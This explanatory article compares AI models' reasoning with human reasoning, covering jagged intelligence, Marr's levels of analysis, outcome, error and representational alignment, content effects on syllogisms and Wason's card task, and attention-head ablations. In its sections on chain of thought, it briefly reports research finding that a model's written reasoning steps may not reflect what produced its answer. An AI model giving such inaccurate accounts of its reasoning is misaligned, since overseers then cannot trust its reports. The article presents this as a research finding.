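# Does AI Reason as People Do? What Alignment with Human Reasoning Would Mean, and How Claims That AI Surpasses It Are Tested

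## What do people mean when they compare AI reasoning with human reasoning?

People who compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human thought usually ask whether AI systems reason as people do or whether they now reason better. Two results from November 2026 are hard to reconcile on both questions. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. He produced it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

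*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests models on 544 questions chosen for being easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of a question. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that, early in 2026, the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people.

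An AI model can be strong in advanced mathematics and unreliable about everyday objects such as mugs, which we would not expect of a person who had settled the Riemann hypothesis. This unevenness is usually called "jagged intelligence," a phrase that The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* traces to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Karpathy contrasted it with the human brain, whose abilities he sees as closely correlated and growing together from birth to adulthood. It is an open question how far a model's mathematical ability extends to other tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that it does not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

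### Matching people and surpassing them

"AI thinks like us" can mean different things, and arguments about AI often shift between these meanings. It can mean that an AI system reasons as people do, reaching its answers in a similar way and making mistakes in similar places. It can also mean that the system shares human values. People who say that AI has matched or surpassed us are often talking only about how well it performs some task compared with people, regardless of how it does so.

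A system can easily get good results without reasoning as people do. The Indian Express points out that a pocket calculator in the 1960s already did sums much faster than a person, but that this did not let it replace an accountant. Its speed was also no evidence that it added the way an accountant does. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) put questions about everyday causes and effects to 142 people and 46 AI models. The people got 71 percent right. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90 and 87 percent, but their answers were less like people's. The model that best matched the human pattern of right and wrong answers, gemma-4-12b, got only 61 percent.

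Reasoning as people do is different from sharing their values. Two lawyers with the same training can argue in the same way for opposite sides, and a system that reasoned exactly as people do could still work toward something no person would want. Writers on AI use the word "alignment" for both kinds of match, which can cause confusion. Cognitive alignment is a match between how an AI system reasons and how people reason, and it can hold by one standard and fail by another. Value alignment is a match between what the system aims at or approves of and what people value or would endorse.

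Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, told WBUR's *Brainwaves* that "thinking" is not really a scientific term, and that its meaning has shifted over time, often in response to AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, many people took thought to be a sequence of logical steps, and the first AI researchers tried to write those steps into programs by hand. According to Mitchell, this worked badly, and people turned out not to think that way.

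### Language models and chains of thought

Today's systems learn from data instead. Most of the ones that researchers compare with people are language models, which are first trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weighted connections inside the model to improve its predictions. In Mitchell's example of a sentence about what someone ate for breakfast, a trained model gives "a bowl of oatmeal" a high probability and "a pile of children's blocks" a very low one. Developers then train the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. They train it on conversations so that it can work as a chatbot, and they also train it to avoid toxic or biased replies.

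In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) uses the 15 puzzle to show how predicting words could amount to solving problems. The puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square on a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia invented a language for it with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a period. Each sentence starts with 16 symbols that record the scrambled board, then lists the numbers of the tiles in the order they move, and ends with a period when the puzzle is solved. A model that has learned to continue such sentences is in effect choosing a move each time it predicts a symbol. If it can do so correctly for any scrambled board, Bhatia suggests, one could argue that it has learned to solve the puzzle.

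A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Such models were still new in 2024. Writers put "reasoning" in quotation marks more often then, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

A medical problem that psychologists have long set for people shows what the steps can do. In the version that Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, give, 1 percent of the women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80 percent chance of a positive test, and a woman without it has a 10 percent chance. If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer? A chain of thought might run:

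> Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. The other 990 do not have cancer, but 10 percent of them, or 99 women, also test positive. That makes 8 + 99 = 107 positive tests. Of those 107 women, 8 have cancer, so the answer is 8/107, or about 7.5 percent.

The model predicts each line of the chain from the question and the lines it has already written, so the 8 and the 107 are in the text when it reaches the division. Without the chain, it would have to produce "7.5 percent" immediately after the question. Most people, including physicians, expect a much higher figure than that. They do substantially better when the question gives counts of women instead of percentages.

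The steps that a reasoning model writes out resemble a person's working notes, but they may not report what actually produced the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that reasoning models are thinking at all. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a 2025 lecture in which he asked his audience to imagine a fitness trainer telling a client over the phone to do ten crunches. The client makes noises of effort and says that he has finished, and the trainer cannot tell whether he did them.

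### How people reason

Psychologists count several activities as reasoning. Deduction means working out what must be true if the premises are true. Since anyone on Tower Bridge is in London, for example, a person who is not in London is not on Tower Bridge. Induction means going from particular cases to a general rule that they support but don't guarantee, as when a child who has met several barking dogs expects the next dog to bark. Analogy means applying a pattern from one case to another. In an example from Live Science's *Scientists discover major differences in how humans and AI 'think'*, most people who are told that abcd becomes abce will say that ijkl becomes ijkm. Causal judgment means working out what causes what, such as whether a falling glass is more likely to break on tile or on carpet.

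Deduction is the easiest of these to mark, because logic settles the right answer. Psychologists have also drawn from it some of their clearest evidence that people depart from logic in regular ways. The best-known example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. The participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The participant is told that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other, and must say which cards need to be turned over to check this rule.

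The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K does not matter because the rule covers only vowels, and the 4 does not matter because the rule holds whatever is on its back. Bruckmaier and colleagues report that five of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right, while 46 percent chose A and 4, and 33 percent chose A alone. Nearly four in five students gave one of the same two wrong answers, which would be unlikely if they were guessing. Some participants defended their mistake even after turning over the 7 and finding an A, maintaining that there had been no need to choose the 7.

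*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* gives a common explanation for this mistake. People confuse "no even number, therefore no vowel", which follows from the rule, with "an even number, therefore a vowel", which does not.

The same logic is much easier when the rule is about drinking age. Suppose that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and each card represents a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The cards to turn over are the beer and the 16, which correspond to the A and the 7. When Richard Griggs and James Cox tried a drinking-age version in 1982, asking people to imagine themselves as police officers, 75 percent solved it, according to Nautilus.

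Psychologists call this a content effect: a change in accuracy that comes from what a problem is about while its logical form stays the same. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and, counting only the four standard answers, found the correct choice in 19 percent of cases with abstract rules and 64 percent with rules about what people may or must do. But the bar version also changes the task, because participants look for customers who may be breaking a rule, while Wason's students had to find out whether a rule was true. When the task stayed the same as Wason's but used everyday rules, such as ones about destinations and means of transport, the share of correct choices rose only to 29 percent. Part of the larger increase may therefore come from the changed task and not from familiar content. Psychologists have not agreed on an explanation.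 Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and called that embarrassing for cognitive science.

This complicates comparisons with AI, because reasoning as people do and reasoning correctly are different targets. In Wason's card task, a system that picks A and 7 every time reasons correctly but unlike most people. If it instead picks A and 4 but does well on the version about drinking age in a bar, it is worse at logic but matches people better.

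### Marr's three levels

Two reasoners can also be alike in one respect and different in another. The standard terms for describing these respects come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained them in his book *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The first level, which Marr called computational, concerns what the register does and why. The register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr noted that these conditions are enough to define addition. The second level is how the register represents numbers and the algorithm it uses to add them. For example, it might use decimal digits and start from the right, carrying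 when a column exceeds nine. The third level is the physical medium, here wires and transistors.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the register, but in a different medium. Two people can also compute the same thing by different procedures, as when one solves the screening problem with a formula from probability theory and the other counts through 1,000 imaginary women.

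Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to AI. At the computational level, investigators start with an advantage because developers chose the model's training objective, and investigators can use it to predict some of the model's errors. A model that learned to predict likely text should do worse when the right answer is unlikely text. GPT-4, now an old model, showed this pattern. When researchers asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

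The procedure is harder to identify. Training adjusts billions of parameters automatically, which, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, makes it difficult to say what any one of them is for or what procedure produces a decision. Researchers therefore borrow methods from cognitive psychology, such as looking for systematic errors and asking for similarity judgments. For the third level, they examine artificial neurons and the circuits these form, much as neuroscientists study brain cells.

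Errors are useful evidence about procedure because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He learned this from his own work on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for stereo vision, but experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain does not use that algorithm. Their second algorithm, from 1979, matched the evidence better, and Marr thought it was roughly the one the brain uses. Both algorithms shared the same theory of what the visual system has to compute.

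## What would count as AI reasoning being aligned with human reasoning?

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to allocate donated kidneys the way one of its physicians would. This could mean at least five things. The system could choose the same patients as the physician. It could make mistakes in the same cases. It could follow the same procedure, perhaps ruling out some patients first and then comparing the rest. It could represent the patients similarly, so that two patients who seem alike to the physician also produce similar activity inside the system. Or it could respond to the same reasons, changing its choice when it learns something that would change hers.

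These possible standards for cognitive alignment run from least to most demanding. The order is only rough, because a system can meet a demanding standard and fail an easier one. For example, it might respond to every reason the physician cares about but weigh those reasons by a different procedure.

### The same answers

Outcome agreement, or how often an AI system and people give the same answer, is the easiest of these to measure. The best-known case for judging a machine by its answers comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it. Turing found that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine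 in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

Turing wanted to know whether machines think, not whether they think as we do. But his test bears on both questions, because it considers only the replies. There is some case for judging machines this way. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined that we meet Martians, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their movies, and only later discover that their minds work very differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent.

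Block nevertheless believed that behavior is not enough, and he described a machine to prove it. English has a finite number of words, so people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, a huge team lists all the conversations in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine repeats the search with all three lines, and so on. This machine could chat sensibly about anything for an hour. In Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers had thought of every clever reply beforehand.

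Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He ruled out one kind of process but did not require the system to work the way humans do, so he could still count the Martians as intelligent.

But nobody could build his machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, far fewer than in a real conversation, 30 turns could go 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, different ways. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has used such limits to defend Turing. He argued that a pass is not logical proof of intelligence but can still be statistical proof, and that the difference does not matter in practice (Shieber, 2006). In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculated how long a memorizing machine could keep up a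 conversation, given the age of the universe.

I find no comparable defense for a fixed list of questions.

A language model can easily memorize five hundred answers, so if the questions and answers were in its training data, it could score well without working anything out.

Human judges are another weak point. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people talk for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. The study also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that looks for key words such as "father" and replies with stock phrases. Judges took ELIZA for the human 23 percent of the time and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, 21 percent of the time. The judges' verdicts evidently had little to do with how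 well a system could reason.

### The same errors

Two reasoners who are almost always right will almost always agree, however they reason, so their mistakes are more informative. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency, which shows how far two reasoners succeed and fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

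> kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. Kappa is 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

Suppose two reasoners each answer 80 percent of the questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so the expected agreement is 68 percent. If they agree on 90 percent instead, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Out of 100 questions, each reasoner then gets 20 wrong, and both miss the same 15, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

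But if both reasoners were 95 percent accurate, the same 90 percent agreement would mean that they had no mistakes in common, because each would make 5 mistakes in 100 questions and they would disagree on 10. Kappa would be slightly below zero.

Geirhos and his coauthors used the measure to compare people with the neural networks of the time on image recognition. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people, but only about 0.07 between people and either of two networks, one of them designed to resemble the primate visual system. Between the two networks, kappa was 0.711. The figure for pairs of people is a useful yardstick, since it would be odd to expect an AI system to match individual people much more closely than they match each other.

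Two reasoners may still make errors on the same items for unrelated reasons, such as when a question is badly worded or a picture is blurred. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each one gave. On Wason's card task, a person who picks A and 4 and a model that picks only A would count as agreeing because both are wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues regarded consistent errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. Their example was the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort, which put a list in the same order by different methods. Even with the same strategy, though, only systematic errors can be expected to match, since two people who both add column by column may slip on different sums. And when both reasoners are perfect, there are no errors to compare, so expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

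### The same procedure

To meet this standard, an AI system would have to take the same steps as a person, using the same information, which is a match at Marr's second level. In *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) defend this standard for high-stakes decisions, where they think many people will want an AI system to reason as they themselves would and to explain its reasoning truthfully.

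In kidney allocation, a model can match many of people's choices without following the procedure they use. Researchers often model choices between patients as a weighted sum, in which a patient gets a set number of points for each year a transplant would add to their life and another for each year on the waiting list, and the highest total wins. But when interviewers asked people how they decided, many described rules with thresholds. For instance, someone might first exclude any patient who would gain less than five years from a transplant, then choose whoever had waited longest. The two methods will often pick the same patient. They can pick different ones in cases such as when a patient falls just below the threshold but has waited far longer than anyone else, and a test with few such cases will not reveal the difference.

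A chain of thought that reads like a person's reasoning does not show that the model reasons as people do, either. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that the steps in these texts depend on one another in substantially different ways than readers think. For example, a reader may think step four follows from step three when the model would have written step four without it.

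The human side of the comparison is uncertain too, because people can misreport how they decide. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence. Researchers can ask people to think aloud, track which facts they look at first, or change a fact that someone claims to care about and see whether the decision changes. If the results agree, researchers can be more confident they have found the person's procedure.

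### The same internal representations

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Researchers cannot simply compare a brain and a language model neuron by neuron, because their parts do not correspond one to one, but they can compare which things each system represents as similar.

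A common way to measure alignment is to record each system's response to a set of items and calculate how far apart the responses are for every pair of items. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers mean that the two items are less alike.

| Pair | Person (0–10) | Model A (0–1) | Model B (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, banana | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Basketball, hockey stick | 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
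| Orange, basketball | 6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Banana, hockey stick | 7 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Banana, basketball | 8 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Orange, hockey stick | 9 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The person groups the fruit together and the sports equipment together. Model A uses a different scale but puts the six pairs in the same order, so its rank correlation with the person is a perfect 1. Model B groups things by shape, with the orange next to the basketball. Its correlation is still 0.54 because the last two pairs differ in both shape and kind, so both the person and the model place the items in each of those pairs far apart.

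Model B could look perfect if the items were an orange, an apple, a pencil and a pen, because grouping by shape and grouping by kind would give the same result. Shape and texture likewise go together in ordinary photographs, which can hide the fact that people and image-recognition networks rely on them to different degrees. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore recommend varied sets of items, including some in which such features don't go together.

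The method is useful partly because it works across very different systems. Neuroscientists have used it to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with brain scans of people. But similar representations do not guarantee similar behavior, since two systems can represent a scene alike at an early stage and then do different things with it. Greater similarity to people also does not always improve performance. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) describes a U-shaped relationship in which the models most and least like people both learned from a few examples better than the models in between.

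### The same reasons

In philosophy, a normative reason is a fact that counts in favor of an action, as *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) puts it. If a patient will die within days without a kidney, that fact is a reason to treat that patient first. An AI system would respond to the same reasons as a physician if its choices changed when such facts changed and stayed the same when only irrelevant details, such as the patient's name, changed.

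*Against Coercion* (2026) takes this idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and applies it to AI. Its standard is fairly low. A system need not always choose the best action, and current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons already. The paper argues, in part, that a model could not handle demanding conversations unless it could track what its users want and why. It then suggests that a model that can respond to its users' reasons can also respond to its own, which seems to me a weak step.

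 A good salesperson can follow a customer's reasons closely without sharing any of them.

A system can also meet this standard by accident if it responds to something that usually accompanies the reason. Suppose the sickest patients are usually in intensive care. A system that favored patients in intensive care would seem to respond to how ill people were, until the ward filled up and a very sick patient had to wait elsewhere. Testers can catch this by changing one fact at a time, but only if they think to change the right one.

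Some philosophers would not be satisfied even then. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a skeptical position that current AI systems can act in accordance with reasons, but not for them. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, which is a good reason to do so, but few people would say that the thermostat acts for that reason. Behavior alone may not show which description fits a language model. For many practical purposes, though, it matters more whether the system would respond correctly in untested cases.

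### Which people set the standard?

Each of these comparisons depends on which people the AI system is compared with, since people reason differently. A logician and a typical student, for example, would differ on Wason's card task. The standard can be descriptive, based on how people actually reason, or normative, based on how they ought to reason. Philosophers disagree about how much the two can differ.

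According to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, we justify rules of reasoning and the particular inferences we accept by checking them against each other. When the two conflict, we adjust one or the other until they fit. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium, and Goodman thought that no further justification was needed.

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, objected that bad rules can pass this test. Many gamblers believe that a number becomes more likely the longer it fails to come up, and they would endorse this rule if asked. A logic textbook from 1874 taught it. In another of their examples, 581 patients recovered with a treatment and 83 did not, while 287 recovered without it and 41 did not, so the recovery rate was 87.5 percent in both groups. Many people conclude from such counts that the treatment works, and some defend this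 by pointing out that most treated patients recovered.

These people might give up their rules if they thought harder, but where reflection leads can depend on who guides it. Stich and Nisbett found that they could often talk someone out of the gambler's fallacy by asking how past throws of the dice could affect future ones. But they also got a few people to doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin must produce extra tails after a run of heads to even things out.

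Stich and Nisbett next considered making experts the standard, so that a rule is justified if it fits the experts' considered practice. This deals with the gambler, but it implies that anyone who says the experts are wrong about a rule is contradicting himself, when his claim is coherent even if it is foolish. The two concluded that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate.

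In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended the rationality of ordinary people. His argument relies on the distinction between competence, the ability a reasoner has, and performance, what the reasoner shows under particular conditions. For example, a person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar of the language. According to *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994), Cohen argues that our intuitions about good reasoning determine both the norms of reasoning and our underlying ability, so the two cannot diverge. The mistakes that psychologists record would then be failures of performance.

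If Cohen is right, an AI system that matched human competence could not be a bad reasoner, though one that matched human performance could. But his argument is persuasive only if people's intuitions settle on one set of rules, and the conversations that Stich and Nisbett describe suggest that those intuitions may not. Those conversations were informal and involved few people, but some of Wason's participants also defended their mistake.

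A claim that an AI system reasons as people do should specify which people, and under what conditions. Keswani and colleagues choose the way the system's users would reason if they had enough time and information. Users' actual behavior can differ from this. A hiring manager may sincerely value educational diversity yet keep choosing graduates of elite universities. A system trained only on those choices would learn to prefer elite universities. Keswani and colleagues would rather it followed the reasoning the manager endorses.

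### Is a match desirable?

Copying how people reason means copying their errors. A system that matched most physicians on the screening problem, for example, would overestimate the chance of cancer as they do. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) looks forward to systems that reason as we do without our characteristic mistakes. If alignment meant sharing our errors, such systems would be less aligned with us, but that should not concern anyone.

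The main argument for AI that reasons as people do is that it would be easier to predict and understand. People who must rely on a system want to know where it is likely to fail, and that is easier if they can follow its reasoning. In one study that Keswani and colleagues cite, dermatologists trusted an AI system more when its explanations overlapped with their own. But this trust is not always deserved, because a system that shares a doctor's blind spots will also seem reasonable to that doctor.

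Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the United States. They described three imaginary AI systems: one that could not explain its decisions, one that explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one that explained them accurately and reasoned like a person. 86.6 percent of participants could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the humanlike system if all three were equally accurate. A clear majority preferred it in 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants were most likely to have no preference for predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

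Imagining one such situation is an easy requirement to meet. The survey's wording also favored the humanlike system by describing it as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person" and the alternative as one that could feel "foreign". Some participants may have chosen the humanlike system because its reasoning sounded good and the alternative's sounded strange, so they might not have preferred human reasoning to an equally good alternative.

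The survey also assumed equal accuracy, and critics doubt that this assumption will hold. Some say that performance should be the main basis for trust, and others that making a system reason like a person will reduce its accuracy too much. Keswani and colleagues reply that this loss is not inevitable in principle, and they cite early work in which it did not always occur. They also accept that a system that reasons differently from people can catch errors that people miss. A hospital might reasonably want a humanlike system to make decisions on a physician's behalf and a very different one to check them.

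How similar a decision-maker must be to people before they will delegate to it may depend on how the two differ. Military medics told researchers they would let a colleague make triage decisions even if that colleague would take somewhat more or less personal risk than they would. But medics who ignored group membership when choosing whom to treat were often unwilling to delegate to someone who put members of their own group first.

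Training a model to please people also does not necessarily make it more like them. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that the answers people like to receive are not always the ones they would give. Suppose 60 percent of people would answer a question briefly and 40 percent at length, and training triples the relative weight of the long answers because readers prefer them. The model will then answer at length two-thirds of the time, more often than people would, even though every answer it learned from was human.

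Yuan and colleagues tested this on answers people wrote and voted on in online forums. The more heavily they weighted popular answers in training, the worse their models became at predicting new human answers. Favoring unpopular answers or assigning weights at random had the same effect, so the unequal weighting itself caused the decline. Telling a model to play a persona changed its average style but recovered less of the variety in people's answers to the same question. Training directly on human answers worked best, though the researchers warn that more humanlike models could make impersonation and manipulation easier.

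## Do AI systems make the same mistakes as people?

Researchers have compared AI models' mistakes with people's by giving the models many of the problems on which psychologists have found that people make mistakes. How closely the mistakes match depends on the model.

### Believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, such as:

> All lifeguards can swim. Some people who can swim own dogs. Therefore, some lifeguards own dogs.

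Someone might argue that all lifeguards can swim and some swimmers own dogs, so some lifeguards own dogs. The conclusion is probably true, but it does not follow, because the swimmers who own dogs might not include any lifeguards. People are more likely to notice the flaw if "own dogs" is replaced with "are six years old", so that the conclusion is that some lifeguards are six years old. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90 percent of the time when the conclusion was believable.

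For *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave newly written syllogisms to people and to several language models of the time, including GPT-3.5. Both did better when belief and logic supported the same answer. People and most of the models erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. On easier problems, content made no detectable difference to accuracy. For example, when asked to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, both generally concluded that seas are smaller than puddles.

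The researchers also tried Wason's card task, requiring everyone to choose exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People did no better than that overall, although the slowest 15 percent beat chance when the rule was realistic. The models did better than people, and they too generally did better with realistic rules.

But their wrong answers were different. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, like the A and the 4 in Wason's version. Models did this less often and were more likely to pick a card like the K, which the rule does not cover. Part of this difference may come from how Lampinen and colleagues scored the models, because some of the models' errors looked more like people's under another scoring method.

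Later models still show content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 that found them across a range of logical rules, beyond syllogisms and the card task. Writing out the steps does not reliably help. Lampinen and colleagues found that it could make strong models more logical, particularly after they had seen worked examples. But in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility often made the same errors. In one case, the fact that birds are not cows influenced a model's judgment of whether an argument was valid. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models strongly favored an answer before they started writing, they tended to write shorter chains of thought and give fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

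Developers can nearly eliminate the bias if they set out to. A 2026 competition asked teams to build systems that judge syllogisms without being swayed by believability. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

> score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A content effect of zero means that believability makes no difference. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the names of real things. It reached 96.34 percent accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, for a score of 96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15), or about 44.9. Even this small remaining bias cut its score by more than half. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 with a system that reduces each argument to its logical form and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. The lookup uses only the argument's form, so it has no content effect,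 but few people reason that way.

Humanlike errors have also disappeared as general-purpose models improved. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, published on Springer Nature Communities, describes tests of successive OpenAI models on new versions of such problems. The oldest models could not produce sensible answers. The next ones often gave the tempting wrong answer, and ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now old, outperformed people. The problems people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models.

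### Everyday causes and effects

People rarely encounter syllogisms outside a classroom. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore wrote 433 short problems about everyday events, each with a blank and two options for filling it. Their 142 participants answered 55 problems each, and 46 models each answered all 433.

One problem says that Chicago is north of a person called Ali, who then turns around, and asks whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move Chicago. People got 64 percent of such problems right when they concerned distant places and 58 percent when they concerned something nearby, such as a painting. Guessing would give 50 percent. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions, while Chicago brings to mind a map. The gap is small, but the models also did better with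 distant places.

In other problems, Ali turns on a stove. If the soup is on the stove, people and models correctly say that it gets warmer. If the soup is on the table, it should get colder, but both often say that it gets warmer. They don't seem to lack the relevant knowledge. When told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, people usually worked out that it must have been on the table.

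Changing the food can matter even more. When the food on the table was coffee, 79 percent of people correctly said it would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew. The result is so lopsided that I doubt everyone was reasoning badly.

Readers normally assume that a story mentions a stove for a reason, so they may have inferred that Ali was about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. If people and models fill in the story in the same way, they interpret language similarly but do not necessarily share an error of logic.

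Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small Google model, matched people best. The researchers sorted the problems into 11 categories and asked about either the cause or the outcome, which gave 22 groups. For each group, they compared the share of people who were right with how strongly the model favored the right answer. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, so the model mostly struggled with the same kinds of problems as people. The match was looser for individual problems. In a further set where only an object changed, such as coffee to stew, the correlation was 0.40.

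Gemma-4-12b was less accurate than people, who got 71 percent right. A larger version, gemma-4-31b, was about as accurate as people and was also among the closest matches, so a model did not have to be worse than people to resemble them. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which were more accurate than people, resembled them less because they avoided mistakes that people often made. This is partly because a model that makes few errors has few in common with people. Surpassing human accuracy on such problems will therefore tend to make models less like people, at least by this standard.

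Carelessness or guessing cannot explain all the errors people made. Studdiford and Lupyan tested another 70 people and later repeated the questions that each person had got wrong. They estimated that someone who missed a question the first time was about 3.8 times as likely to miss it the second time. Participants also wrote justifications for their answers, including wrong ones, though the researchers had asked them to.

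### Switching off parts of a model

Studdiford and Lupyan next looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance. They examined attention heads, which the paper sometimes calls neurons. These components carry information from one part of a text to another. They tried to separate heads that respond to what a problem is about from heads that respond to its structure.

The researchers made two altered versions of each problem, one that replaced the painting with a mountain, which left the right answer unchanged, and one that replaced "north" with "south", which changed it. They then ran the model on the original problem, but gave one head the activity it had produced for an altered version, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. A head was content-sensitive if the mountain version shifted the answer more, and structure-sensitive if the "south" version did.

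Finally, the researchers switched off heads in gemma-4-12b. Switching off even a few of the most content-sensitive heads made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced this similarity less than switching off randomly chosen heads. The pattern held when they combined results from 15 models.

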